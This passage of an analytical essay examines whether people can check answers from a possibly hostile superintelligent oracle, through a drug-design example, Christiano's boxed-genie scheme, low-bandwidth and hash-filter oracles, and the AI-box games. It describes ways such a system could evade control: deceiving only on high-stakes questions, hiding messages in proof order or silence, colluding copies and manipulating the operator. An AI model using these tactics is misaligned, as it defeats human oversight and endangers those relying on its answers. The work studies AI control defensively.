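The extra heart attacks are easy to miss because heart attacks are common anyway. There would be about 30 in the group on the old treatment and 39 in the group on the new drug. A gap of nine could easily be luck, and about four out of five such trials would fail to detect the increase at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Enrolling more patients would make this harm and the liver failure easier to detect, but only a longer trial could reveal the nerve damage.

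Some harms fall on people who were never in the trial. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, then in their teens or early twenties. A two-year trial that followed only the mothers could not have found these cancers.

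Software testers face the same problem, even though they can run far more tests. A program that takes a 128-bit number as its input has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. If it misbehaves on exactly one, trying inputs one by one would almost certainly miss it, because a computer that had tried a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about a trillionth of them.

With software, though, a proof can sometimes replace the sample, as the programmer Adam Langley argues in *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026). Once the statement about the program is correct, it matters that a proof exists, but hardly matters what the proof contains. Programmers seldom wrote such proofs because they took so much work. The team behind seL4, a small operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software. AI can now do much of that work.

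*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems deliver each answer with a proof that a machine can check. Its examples include a tax calculation and traffic rules for a self-driving car. It excludes free prose, the truth of the inputs, and whether the specification is right. These gaps may be tolerable for a tax return, but a drug's safety depends mostly on biological facts that nobody has yet written into a specification.

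### When the buyer never finds out

Shoppers can judge the colour of a coat before they buy it and the taste of tinned fish once they open it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described qualities that a buyer cannot judge even after use. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. A patient whose appendix was healthy feels much the same after the operation as one whose appendix was diseased, so neither can tell whether the surgeon's advice was good. Economists call such products and services credence goods.

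Much of what people might want from a superintelligence would be a credence good. Suppose a government asks an oracle how to avoid a war, follows the plan, and no war breaks out. The plan may have worked, but there might have been no war anyway, or the government might have given up far more than it needed to. A laboratory that asks which of three research projects to fund, and funds only that one, never learns what the others would have produced. The cancer drug is partly a credence good too, because doctors can see the tumours shrink but can't tell whether the oracle withheld a safer molecule.

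People can threaten dishonest sellers of credence goods with punishment, but they can also remove the sellers' reason to lie. A car owner can pay one garage to find the fault and another to repair it, so that the first garage earns nothing by inventing faults. The operator cannot remove the oracle's reason to lie without knowing what it would gain from lying.

Philosophers have approached the same difficulty through the question of whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice cannot judge. Goldman considers five sources of evidence:

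- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by qualified people, including diplomas
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The operator has one expert instead of two, and that expert is far more capable than anyone Goldman had in mind.

Arguments help a novice who can follow them, but novices rarely can, because an expert's premises usually belong to the field the novice does not know. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls trying to assess the issue for oneself "extremely unpromising". Goldman suggests that a novice can still notice which expert answers every objection, and infer that this expert probably knows more. But a superintelligence could answer every objection whichever side it took, so its success in debate would not be evidence that it was right. A formal proof avoids this problem because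 a machine can check each step.

Agreement among experts also loses much of its value. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers accept every word, and doubts that having more of them makes the guru more credible. A thousand copies of the same oracle would be much like these followers. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general. If followers would leave a guru after a serious mistake, their staying is some evidence that the guru is credible. But copies that share the oracle's aims would have no such reason to leave.

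Human examiners can appraise someone's command of methods they have mastered, as when they award a diploma, but none has mastered everything a superintelligence can do. Other AI systems, or tools for examining the oracle's workings, might help, though the operator would need reasons to trust those as well. Checking the oracle's interests is even less useful. A patient can ask whether a surgeon earns more by operating, but an operator who could find out the oracle's goals would have little need for the tests.

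### Why a good track record is weak evidence

Goldman is more hopeful about track records. Most people cannot predict the next eclipse, but they can look up on the day an astronomer predicted and see whether it happens. If the astronomer keeps being right, a novice can recognise that expertise without learning any astronomy.

An oracle could show its competence by answering checkable questions. If it answered 1,000 without a mistake, we could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that its error rate was below 0.3 per cent, provided that later questions were of the same kind and the oracle treated them the same way.

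The record contains only answers that people could check, but the operator wants to use it to decide whether to trust an answer that they can't. A deceptive oracle could answer 1,000 questions about eclipses and factorisations correctly, because errors would expose it and gain it nothing, and wait for a question that mattered before deceiving anyone. An equally competent honest oracle would have the same record. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the record is good evidence of ability but no evidence of honest aims.

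The oracle can wait like this only if it can recognise the question that matters. Suppose the operator asks 100 questions that all seem equally important, plans to use only one of the answers, and checks the other 99. An oracle that corrupts one answer at random has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the one the operator will use, and a 99 per cent chance of getting caught. This method can save money on expensive checks. But it works only if the operator could have checked any of the 100 answers, so it does not help when no test exists. It also fails if the important question stands out, as a request for a cancer drug would after months of arithmetic.

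If an operator asks an oracle a single question and then destroys it, the oracle cannot wait for a later opportunity, but it also has no track record.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The operator hopes to check an answer that no human could have produced. Jan Leike, who then led a team at OpenAI working on aligning AI with human intentions, defended a general version of this hope in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that evaluating something is usually easier than making it. For example, people can compare smartphones they could never build, and academics can review research they did not do.

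In computer science, a problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly confirm a correct "yes" answer when given a suitable piece of evidence, such as the factors of a number. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. NP also leaves out questions for which no such evidence exists.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A person can therefore easily write a program that stops and still be unable to check whether a stranger's program does.

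In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky reached the more pessimistic conclusion that no answer humans could check would be powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. This claim concerns one extreme task, so an operator who wants a cancer drug could accept it and still hope to check the drug.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives examples of tasks that are easy and hard to verify in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check, while a new diet takes seconds to propose and years to test. Wei's "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. The Riemann proof fits this well. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky meant this as a warning,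 because improving AI is itself testable. If Wei is right, developers will also find it hardest to train a system and measure its performance on the questions whose answers an operator is least able to check.

Much of this dispute is about what a check has to achieve. Leike's shoppers can pick a good phone without proving that it has no hidden fault, because they are buying from companies that mostly want their phones to work. The operator has one design, from a maker who may have hidden a fault on purpose, and has to rule that out. An honest programmer can write a short, safe program in an afternoon, but may need weeks to search a stranger's 10,000 lines for a back door, and may still miss it. Leike's claim is often right for ordinary products from well-meaning makers, but the operator can rely on it much less when an answer comes from a possible saboteur.

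The operator can make checking easier by requiring the oracle to prove its answers. Despite Turing's result, anyone can check a program that comes with a formal proof that it stops. An operator could refuse every answer that lacks a formal proof, but would have to give up all the questions for which nobody can write a suitable statement to prove. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, saw mathematics as a good place to begin work on safer oracles. They also warned that an oracle could use hard-to-verify answers to carry out intricate plans without its user's knowledge.

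An automatic filter would not solve the problem. Theoretical work in cryptography implies that, under standard assumptions, some AI systems can produce harmful outputs that no filter with much less computing power can reliably catch. For the cancer drug, the operator could still ask for a proof that the molecule binds to its target in a particular chemical model. Chemists might find that proof valuable, but they would still need to test the molecule in patients to learn what it does to the human liver.

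## Correct answers that are still harmful

Suppose chemists had a perfect test of whether a drug cures a cancer. A drug that passed would work, but it could still cause damage that the test does not measure. How likely such damage is depends on who chose the drug from among the designs that would pass.

If one in 1,000 drug designs that pass the test causes serious hidden damage, an operator who picked a passing design at random would get a harmful one 0.1 per cent of the time. A hostile oracle that knows which designs do the damage can supply a harmful one every time, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases. The safety record of ordinary drugs is therefore a poor guide to the safety of the oracle's designs, because the chemists who designed ordinary drugs were not looking for harmful ones.

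The hostile oracle needs at least one harmful design to choose from. If a fraction ε of passing designs are harmful and the oracle can choose among N passing designs, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, or roughly N × ε when this chance is small. The table uses the same rate, ε = 1/1,000.

| Passing designs to choose from | Bits of choice | Risk if the operator picks at random | Risk if a hostile oracle picks |
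|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 32 | 5 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% | 64% |
| 16,384 | 14 | 0.1% | over 99.99% |

A bit is one choice between two options. If 1,024 designs pass, the oracle has 10 bits of choice, because ten such choices can single out one design from 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten bits are usually enough for the oracle to find a design with a harm that affects one design in 1,000, and 20 bits are usually enough for a harm that affects one in a million.

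Cryptographers worry about the same effect. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and standards bodies recommend which curves to use. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, apply this formula to a person who picks the curve and secretly knows of a weakness that affects a small fraction of curves. Standards bodies publish selection rules to show that they did not hand-pick a weak curve. But Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, found that one plausible set of rules would still let an attacker exploit a one-in-a-million weakness.

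A valid formal proof can still carry a hidden message in the order of its steps. If a proof uses 20 minor results that don't depend on each other, its author can put them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and a proof checker would accept every one. The choice of order can encode 61 bits, enough for any message of 12 letters.

Data can carry something unwanted even when nobody chose it for that purpose. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a language model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too. According to the paper's title, this is an artifact of LoRA, a training method that needs less computation than full training because it adjusts only a small set of numbers added to the model. Whatever the cause, someone who checked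 the lists for mentions of cats would have found none.

### Christiano's genies

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2010) proposed a way to take this choice away from a hostile system. He imagines a bottled genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists combined and wants to destroy civilisation. Its owner can destroy it or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. The genie wants to be released even more than it wants to destroy civilisation. The owner can also summon as many new genies as they like.

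The genie can communicate only through an automatic filter. The owner asks for something a computer can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and will release the genie only if it succeeds. In the simplest version, the filter lets only valid proofs through. Christiano rejected this version because a valid proof could also contain a threat that tricks the owner into giving the genie more influence.

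In the next version, the owner never sees the proof. The genie submits it to the filter, which shows the owner only "yes" or "no". The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always replies at the end of that time, so the genie can't send a signal through the timing of the reply. The genie also can't get a false "yes", because the filter requires a real proof.

An owner who knows only that a proof exists can reconstruct one by asking many genies one question each. Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the only valid ones the genies can find are 0110, 0111, 1001 and 1100. The owner first looks for the length of the shortest proof, and then for the first proof of that length in alphabetical order, with 0 before 1.

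| Request to a new genie | Filter's reply | What the owner knows |
|---|---|---|
| A proof with 1 digit | No | |
| A proof with 2 digits | No | |
| A proof with 3 digits | No | |
| A proof with 4 digits | Yes | It has 4 digits |
| One that starts with 0 | Yes | 0 _ _ _ |
| One that starts with 00 | No | 0 1 _ _ |
| One that starts with 010 | No | 0 1 1 _ |
| The string 0110 | Yes | 0 1 1 0 |

This takes eight questions for four digits, or two per bit. A proof a trillion bits long would take about two trillion questions. Christiano describes a faster method that needs about 80. The owner finds the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. The owner then adds random conditions, each ruling out about half of the remaining proofs, and uses about 40 more questions to find how many conditions would leave only one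 proof. The filter can then release that proof in full, because the last genie has no other proof to send.

If every genie does its best, none of them chooses which proof comes out. The slow method produces the shortest and alphabetically first proof they can find, and the fast one produces a random proof. In a comment on Christiano's post, jimrandomh explained that the danger was a correct proof whose other features the genie had chosen to harm the reader, rather than an incorrect proof.

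Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, asked why the owner couldn't just request the shortest proof. The owner could check that the proof was valid, but not that the genie knew no shorter one. Christiano doubted that even a very capable genie could prove this in a form short enough to check. Splitting the request into many small ones gives each genie a task whose success the filter can confirm.

If such a filter existed for drugs, the scheme would reduce the risk in the earlier example from 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but no further. Christiano notes that the owner would still be in danger if almost every cancer cure also wiped out humanity. The scheme also depends on a reward, which the operator with the cancer drug doesn't offer because they plan to destroy the oracle whether it succeeds or fails.

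### Why the genies might cooperate

A genie can still cheat by failing on purpose. Suppose 1100 is the only one of the four proofs that contains a dangerous message. The owner asks one genie for a proof that starts with 0. It submits nothing, so the owner concludes that the first digit is 1. The owner then asks the next genie for a proof that starts with 10. It also submits nothing, although it could have submitted 1001. The owner now looks for proofs that start with 11 and ends up with 1100.

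The owner destroys both genies for failing. Christiano argued in defence that no genie would accept this, because each cares most about its own release. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the genies might cooperate without any contact, because each could predict what others in the same situation would do. The LessWrong entry *Acausal Trade* describes this kind of arrangement, in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they can't communicate.

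The commenter nshepperd suggested that genies with different goals could all gain from the same harmful proof. Suppose one wants paperclips, another staples and a third buckets. They could all refuse to submit any proof except one that leads people to build a free AI, which would then make some of each. If a genie values its share of these more than its own release, it will accept destruction. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, pointed out that the genies could agree on a proof without discussing it by settling on an obvious choice, such as the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message.

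Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme, but said the owner needs a genie that values its release more than anything it could gain later. One example is an AI that cares only about whether somebody presses its reward button before its punishment button. He thought this would be much easier to build than an AI with good values. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could give an AI such a stable goal would already have solved a large part of the problem. The operator with the cancer drug has not solved that part, because they don't know what their oracle wants.

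Christiano later added a note to his post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referring readers to comments by Wei Dai and cousin_it. According to cousin_it, a genie that considers every world that could contain an AI like itself might work out that people run many AIs in boxes, and conspire with those AIs. It might also suspect that somebody is simulating it. Christiano gave the example of an AI that wants its reward button pressed but doesn't press it, because it fears that the real button will be pressed only if the simulated one is not. Another commenter thought that real AIs wouldn't be able to infer this much from so little information.

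Wei Dai's comment, posted about two years after the original, is more damaging. A genie might commit itself to cooperating before it knows whether it will lose by doing so. In the four-digit example, the owner releases three of the eight genies and destroys five, whether they all do their best or conspire to produce 1100. A genie that doesn't yet know which question it will get therefore has the same chance of release either way. If it cares first about its release and second about harming people, it should prefer the conspiracy. I chose the digits to make the numbers match, but the example shows that genies may cooperate even if they care most about release.

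Once a genie hears its question, it may find that the conspiracy requires its destruction. Whether it should still keep its commitment is a hard problem in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. The post Wei Dai cited, *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty*, describes a similar case with two AIs, one wanting paperclips and the other staples. The millionth digit of pi determines which AI controls the universe. The AI in control can make 10¹⁰ of its favourite object, or hand over control and let the other make 10²⁰ of its own.

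Before either AI has calculated the digit, both would do better by agreeing that whichever gets control will hand it to the other. Each would then have a 50% chance of 10²⁰ objects instead of 10¹⁰. After the calculation, the AI in control gains nothing by handing it over. Nesov and Wei Dai discussed the problem at length, and both ended up unsure what the right decision was.

Christiano replied to Wei Dai that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that the scheme didn't work. He had hoped to show that genies wouldn't cooperate, but nobody knew how to prove that, although the objections don't prove that they would.

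Asking only questions with a single correct answer, as jsteinhardt suggested, reduces the danger. An example is factorising 8,051 with the smaller factor first. A hostile oracle can refuse to answer, but it can't choose a more harmful factorisation. If the operator asks for a cancer drug, however, many different molecules might work, and the oracle could choose a more harmful one.

### Choosing from a short list

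The operator could instead let the oracle choose only from a few answers that people have already examined. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a low-bandwidth oracle. The most extreme version can answer only yes or no, and Sarma and Hay note that Armstrong, Bostrom and Sandberg had suggested this restriction earlier. The list can also be longer, as long as nothing on it could lead to the oracle's escape. If people can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can allow every shorter message.

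For the cancer drug, chemists might list eight molecules they already consider worth testing, and the oracle would name one. If one such molecule in 1,000 is secretly harmful, there is a 0.8 per cent chance that the list contains a harmful one for a hostile oracle to choose. That is eight times the risk of a random pick, but far below 100 per cent. However, the oracle cannot suggest a molecule the chemists hadn't thought of, and perhaps none of the eight works.

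Armstrong and O'Rourke model the oracle as a system that maximises a reward. In one of their examples, it is asked which company's shares will perform best over the next week. It gets a reward of 1 if its choice comes first, 0 if it comes last, and a value in between for other places. The reward must depend only on this one answer, because an oracle that also maximised rewards from later questions could give a series of answers that are each safe but together help it escape.

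An oracle's advice can be hard to judge, such as when it recommends which research project to fund. One proposal is for a laboratory to fund the recommended project and another chosen at random from the list of candidates, then reward the oracle according to how much better the recommended project does. This means paying for a second project just to evaluate the advice.

Predictions can also cause harm because people react to them. Suppose an oracle must answer yes or no to whether a bank will fail this month. If it answers yes, customers may rush to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. If it answers no, they leave their money in the bank, and it survives. Either answer would be correct, so the oracle can choose the outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that only makes predictions and has no goals of its own, recognises that even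 such a system might be free to choose among self-fulfilling predictions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend avoiding questions like this one in favor of questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) instead proposes that the oracle return a set of answers rather than pick one of the self-fulfilling ones. People would then know that the bank could fail or survive, and would have to decide for themselves what to do about it.

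Short answers become more dangerous when people combine them. In another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they need 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle's 32 possible messages are safe on their own, but nobody has established that all 1,024 combinations are safe. Similarly, a person can clean safely with either bleach or vinegar, but mixing them produces poisonous chlorine gas.

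If two oracles each supply half of an answer and people can verify the first half before running the second oracle, they can reward the first oracle, shut it down and carry on. Often people can't check half an answer, just as they can't test half a molecule. The oracles could then each supply half of a dangerous message that gets both of them released. If the second oracle sees the first half before it answers, the oracles don't need the exotic reasoning that Yudkowsky described. The first only has to expect the second to finish the message because both would benefit.

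### Adding a random requirement

Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) suggests a way to get long answers without letting a hostile system choose freely among them. The operator asks for an answer that meets their needs and also satisfies a random requirement unrelated to its quality.

Suppose a million designs would pass the operator's tests and only ten are dangerous. The operator randomly selects a hash function, which here turns any text into a number from 0 to 999, and accepts a design only if its number is 0. Each design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of qualifying, so about 1,000 of the million remain. The chance that any of the ten dangerous designs is among them is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. The chance that none of the million qualifies is below 0.1 per cent.

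In general, let S be the number of passing designs, D the number of those that are dangerous, and m the number of values the hash function can give. The chance that a dangerous design qualifies is at most D ÷ m, and the chance that nothing qualifies is less than m ÷ S. The operator wants both chances to be small, so m must be much larger than D and much smaller than S. This is possible only if dangerous designs are very rare among those that pass.

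Harmful designs are too common in the example at the start of this section, where one passing design in 1,000 is harmful. A million passing designs would include 1,000 harmful ones, and a requirement that accepts one design in 1,000 would leave about one of them. If the requirement accepts only one in 30,000, the chance that a harmful design qualifies is about 3 per cent, and the chance that nothing qualifies could be almost as high. This stricter requirement is still much better than letting the oracle choose freely.

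The operator would also have to fix a single way of writing down each molecule. Otherwise the oracle could rewrite one dangerous design thousands of times until some version happened to have the number 0.

Fischer argues that dangerous designs are rare because taking over the world is extremely difficult, so few answers could accomplish it by chance. But he doesn't know how an operator should choose m, which requires at least a rough idea of how many designs are useful and how many are dangerous. If the oracle gives no answer, the operator might think the requirement was too strict and relax it. A hostile oracle could stay silent until the operator had relaxed it enough for a dangerous design to qualify. Fischer suggests comparing several different oracles, but concedes that this would fail if they all used the same strategy.

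Drawing a new hash function each time would not solve this. Suppose 1,000 of a million designs are harmful, and the operator accepts only one design in a million, so that roughly one qualifies per draw. If the operator draws again whenever the oracle is silent, the oracle could stay silent until a harmful design qualifies, which would happen in about one draw out of 1,000. An operator who stopped after ten draws would keep the risk at or below about 1 per cent, but might not get a design at all.

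An oracle can also signal through silence. One commenter noted that it sends one bit per question by choosing whether to answer, and wondered whether a system could conquer the world with a kilobyte of such bits, or about 8,000 questions. Fischer thought the danger might be greater, since the oracle could use its silences to get people to ask different questions or weaken the requirement.

In a comment on Fischer's post, the writer gwern argued that an oracle can do harm by leaving things out. In gwern's example, an operator asks for a plan to cure cancer and receives a long list of computing tasks. Nothing in the plan is malicious, but it never tells the operator to change the default password on a database. Strangers find the database, copy the oracle from its backups and put it on the internet. Most plans would have a flaw like this, because security takes deliberate work. A random requirement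 therefore wouldn't help, since it is useful only if most of the answers that pass are safe.

Fischer replied that this was a different and easier problem. An operator who has ruled out sabotage by a superintelligence only has to guard against accidents and human hackers, for instance by keeping the oracle's computer offline. I think he is right that these are separate dangers, but gwern's example shows that the number of harmful answers depends on what the operator asks for. A single molecule has fewer ways to go wrong than a plan involving hundreds of computers. Another commenter made a similar point about very ambitious requests, most of which would involve technology powerful enough to take over the world, but thought the method looked very useful for anything less ambitious.

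Fischer himself considers the method a last resort and would prefer that nobody build such an oracle.

### What the operator gives up

Each of these methods reduces the harm a hostile oracle can do by its choice of answer, but also reduces what the operator can get from an honest oracle.

| Method | What the oracle can still choose | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only questions with one correct answer | Whether to answer | Most practical questions, including drug design |
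| Reconstruct the answer from yes-or-no replies | Whether to succeed at each step | Answers that a computer cannot check |
| Offer a short list | Any item on the list | Ideas that people have not already had |
| Add a random requirement | Any answer that qualifies, or silence | Most of the good answers |

An answer can contain a great deal of information without giving the oracle any choice. The prime factors of a 600-digit number would fill several lines, but the number itself determines them. To leave the oracle no choice when asking for a drug, the operator would have to add requirements until only one molecule met them all. If those requirements concern the patient's health, the operator must already know what makes one drug safer than another. If they are random, they will usually exclude the best drug along with the dangerous ones.

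An honest oracle that knew which designs were harmful would avoid them if it had a choice. With 1,024 passing designs to choose from, it might find the one with the mildest side effects, and the risk of hidden damage would fall from 0.1 per cent to almost nothing. A random requirement strict enough to leave only one design would bring the risk back up to 0.1 per cent. A hostile oracle choosing among all 1,024 designs would pick a harmful one whenever there was one. If at least one design is sure to be harmful, the operator does better by letting the oracle choose only if the chance that it is hostile is below 1 in 1,000.

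## How an answer can influence the person judging it

According to premise 4, what the oracle writes about a drug can influence how the operator judges it, including how they interpret an odd result and when they stop testing. It doesn't affect how a cell culture responds to the drug.

### Informing, persuading, deceiving and manipulating

Suppose the oracle wants the operator to skip a year-long study of the drug's effects on the liver. It could try to influence the operator in several ways.

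| Kind of influence | What the oracle does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives true and relevant facts | It lists the compounds the liver turns the drug into |
| Persuading | Gives reasons that the operator can examine and reject | It argues that those compounds are harmless at this dose |
| Deceiving | Deliberately causes a false belief | It invents a reassuring result for a similar drug |
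| Manipulating | Bypasses or exploits the operator's reasoning | It praises the operator's boldness just before recommending the shortcut |

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them to avoid that scrutiny. The definition of manipulation in the table is wider because flattery can work without false statements.

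The boundaries between these categories are blurred. The oracle might know 40 relevant findings and have room for 12. The 12 it reports are all true and it makes no recommendation, but each finding suggests that the liver study is unnecessary. Any author has to leave things out, so the selection alone does not show why the oracle chose those 12. It was persuading as well as informing if it picked them for the conclusion they would lead to, and it was deceiving if it knew that the other 28 would reverse that conclusion.

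Persuasion is harder to separate from deception when the conclusion is true. Perhaps the study really is unnecessary, but for a reason no chemist could follow, so the oracle gives a simpler argument that it knows is wrong. A teacher who tells children that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets does something similar. The oracle is still deceiving the operator, and the false argument could do damage later if the operator applied it to another drug.

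Persuasion can become manipulation when an answer is too long to check. An operator given 400 pages of reasons could inspect any one reason, but not all of them before the decision is due. If the operator gives in because there are so many, they have not been persuaded in Simon's sense.

The oracle can also manipulate the operator without deceiving them. It might truthfully describe one child who will die this month if the drug is late. The story is relevant because patients do die when a drug is delayed, but it exploits the operator's reasoning if its vividness makes them forget the thousands of patients an unsafe drug would harm.

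One way to tell useful answers from deceptive ones is to ask whether the operator would stand by their decision after learning how the AI chose its words. But an operator who sees only the words cannot apply this test.

### Why the operator's verdict is not an independent measurement

A chemist who distrusts a supplier can still trust the laboratory scales, because a powder's label doesn't affect its measured weight. But when an operator reads an AI's argument to decide whether it is sound, the AI can influence that decision by tailoring the argument to the operator.

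Suppose a careful operator would approve a dangerously flawed design after reading only 1 in 100 of the possible explanations for it. If honest chemists write the explanations, without choosing them to hide the flaw, the operator wrongly approves the design 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose an oracle can draft 500 explanations, predict how the operator would react to each, and submit one that would win approval. If the operator's reactions are independent, the chance that at least one draft would work is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. This is the same effect as when a hostile oracle picks a harmful molecule from among many that pass.

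No real reader is perfectly predictable, but if the AI had any ability to predict the operator's reactions, the error rate would rise above 1 per cent. The operator could not discover the increase by practising on honest mistakes. Rereading the document would not help much either, because the first reading would already have influenced the operator.

Experiments are less vulnerable to persuasion. An oracle's arguments cannot stop a harmful drug from killing a mouse, but they can affect whether researchers test the drug on mice and whether they blame the drug when one dies.

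### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky's AI-box games, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, are the best-known attempt to show that words alone can change a determined person's decision. He played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July 2002. Both let him out, although he would have paid them $10 and $20 respectively to keep him in. He later played three more games for higher stakes, won one, lost two and stopped.

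Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the first two games, the AI player may lie, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count as being released. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may otherwise resist in any way, including by being illogical or simply refusing.

Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a winning argument would say it would never have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. Some people have suggested the AI player might have argued that a win would make the public take the danger seriously. A gatekeeper might accept that argument in a game, but it would not justify releasing a real AI.

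Three wins out of five is very little data. Even with a random sample of gatekeepers, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. These five weren't a random sample. The one who lost a high-stakes game later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and wanted to see the methods. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Still, Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who could not imagine an AI persuading them to release it. If he kept to that policy, the games suggest that such confidence does not reliably predict what a person will do. They are much weaker evidence of how often a superintelligence would win. It would be far more capable than he is and might have more than two hours, but its gatekeeper would have more at stake than $20.

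Other people have played since, and most of those playing the AI have lost. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* describes Tuxedage's victory over a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had won three games as the AI and lost three, and advises gatekeepers that "by default, they should win". Tuxedage also withheld the logs, but another forum member read those of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

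When asked afterwards whether letting the AI out had been the right decision, SoundLogic was unsure at first. After more thought, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision and described having gone through a "let the AI out of the box phase". By the test suggested earlier, this looks more like manipulation than persuasion. An operator could go through a similar phase about a drug and might not come out of it until patients had taken the drug.

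### Can the operator just say no?

The obvious objection is the one Yudkowsky gave to an imaginary sceptic: "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a post about a game that the AI player lost, planned to concede that each argument might well be true and still refuse. The game would then be two hours of boredom, and the gatekeeper would win.

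A good reply to the claim that a gatekeeper must lose is that the gatekeeper knows the right decision before the conversation begins, so nothing the AI player says needs to affect it. An operator who never intends to release the oracle can likewise refuse every request for release.

An operator who rejects every drug design gets no drug, and might as well have destroyed the oracle before asking. To get any benefit, the operator must accept some designs and reject others based on what they contain. An oracle that can influence that decision only has to get the operator to accept a design, which the operator was already prepared to do.

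The operator could reduce this influence, though, by writing down which studies any drug must pass before asking the question, and by having the oracle return only a molecule, with no explanation. The people who run the trials would then have no explanation to persuade them. This would weaken premise 4 considerably but leave premises 2 and 3 intact, since a molecule can pass every study on the list and still cause harm later. These rules would also be hard to keep, because a new kind of drug may need a study that nobody thought of, and the person best placed to propose one would want to know how the drug works.

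Another commenter on the same post said they would think about a real AI's argument overnight and show it to other intelligent people. Yudkowsky's rules forbid this, but a real operator could do it.

### How persuasive current AI is

The games involved a few people acting parts. Researchers have since measured the persuasiveness of real AI systems on thousands of people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

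The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people, compared with the control group | Further points by which AI beat them |
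|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and one with a canvasser from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence.

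Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did about as well as the coached debaters.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This is less reassuring for the operator, because a mistaken belief on the day they approve the drug is enough for a deception to succeed.

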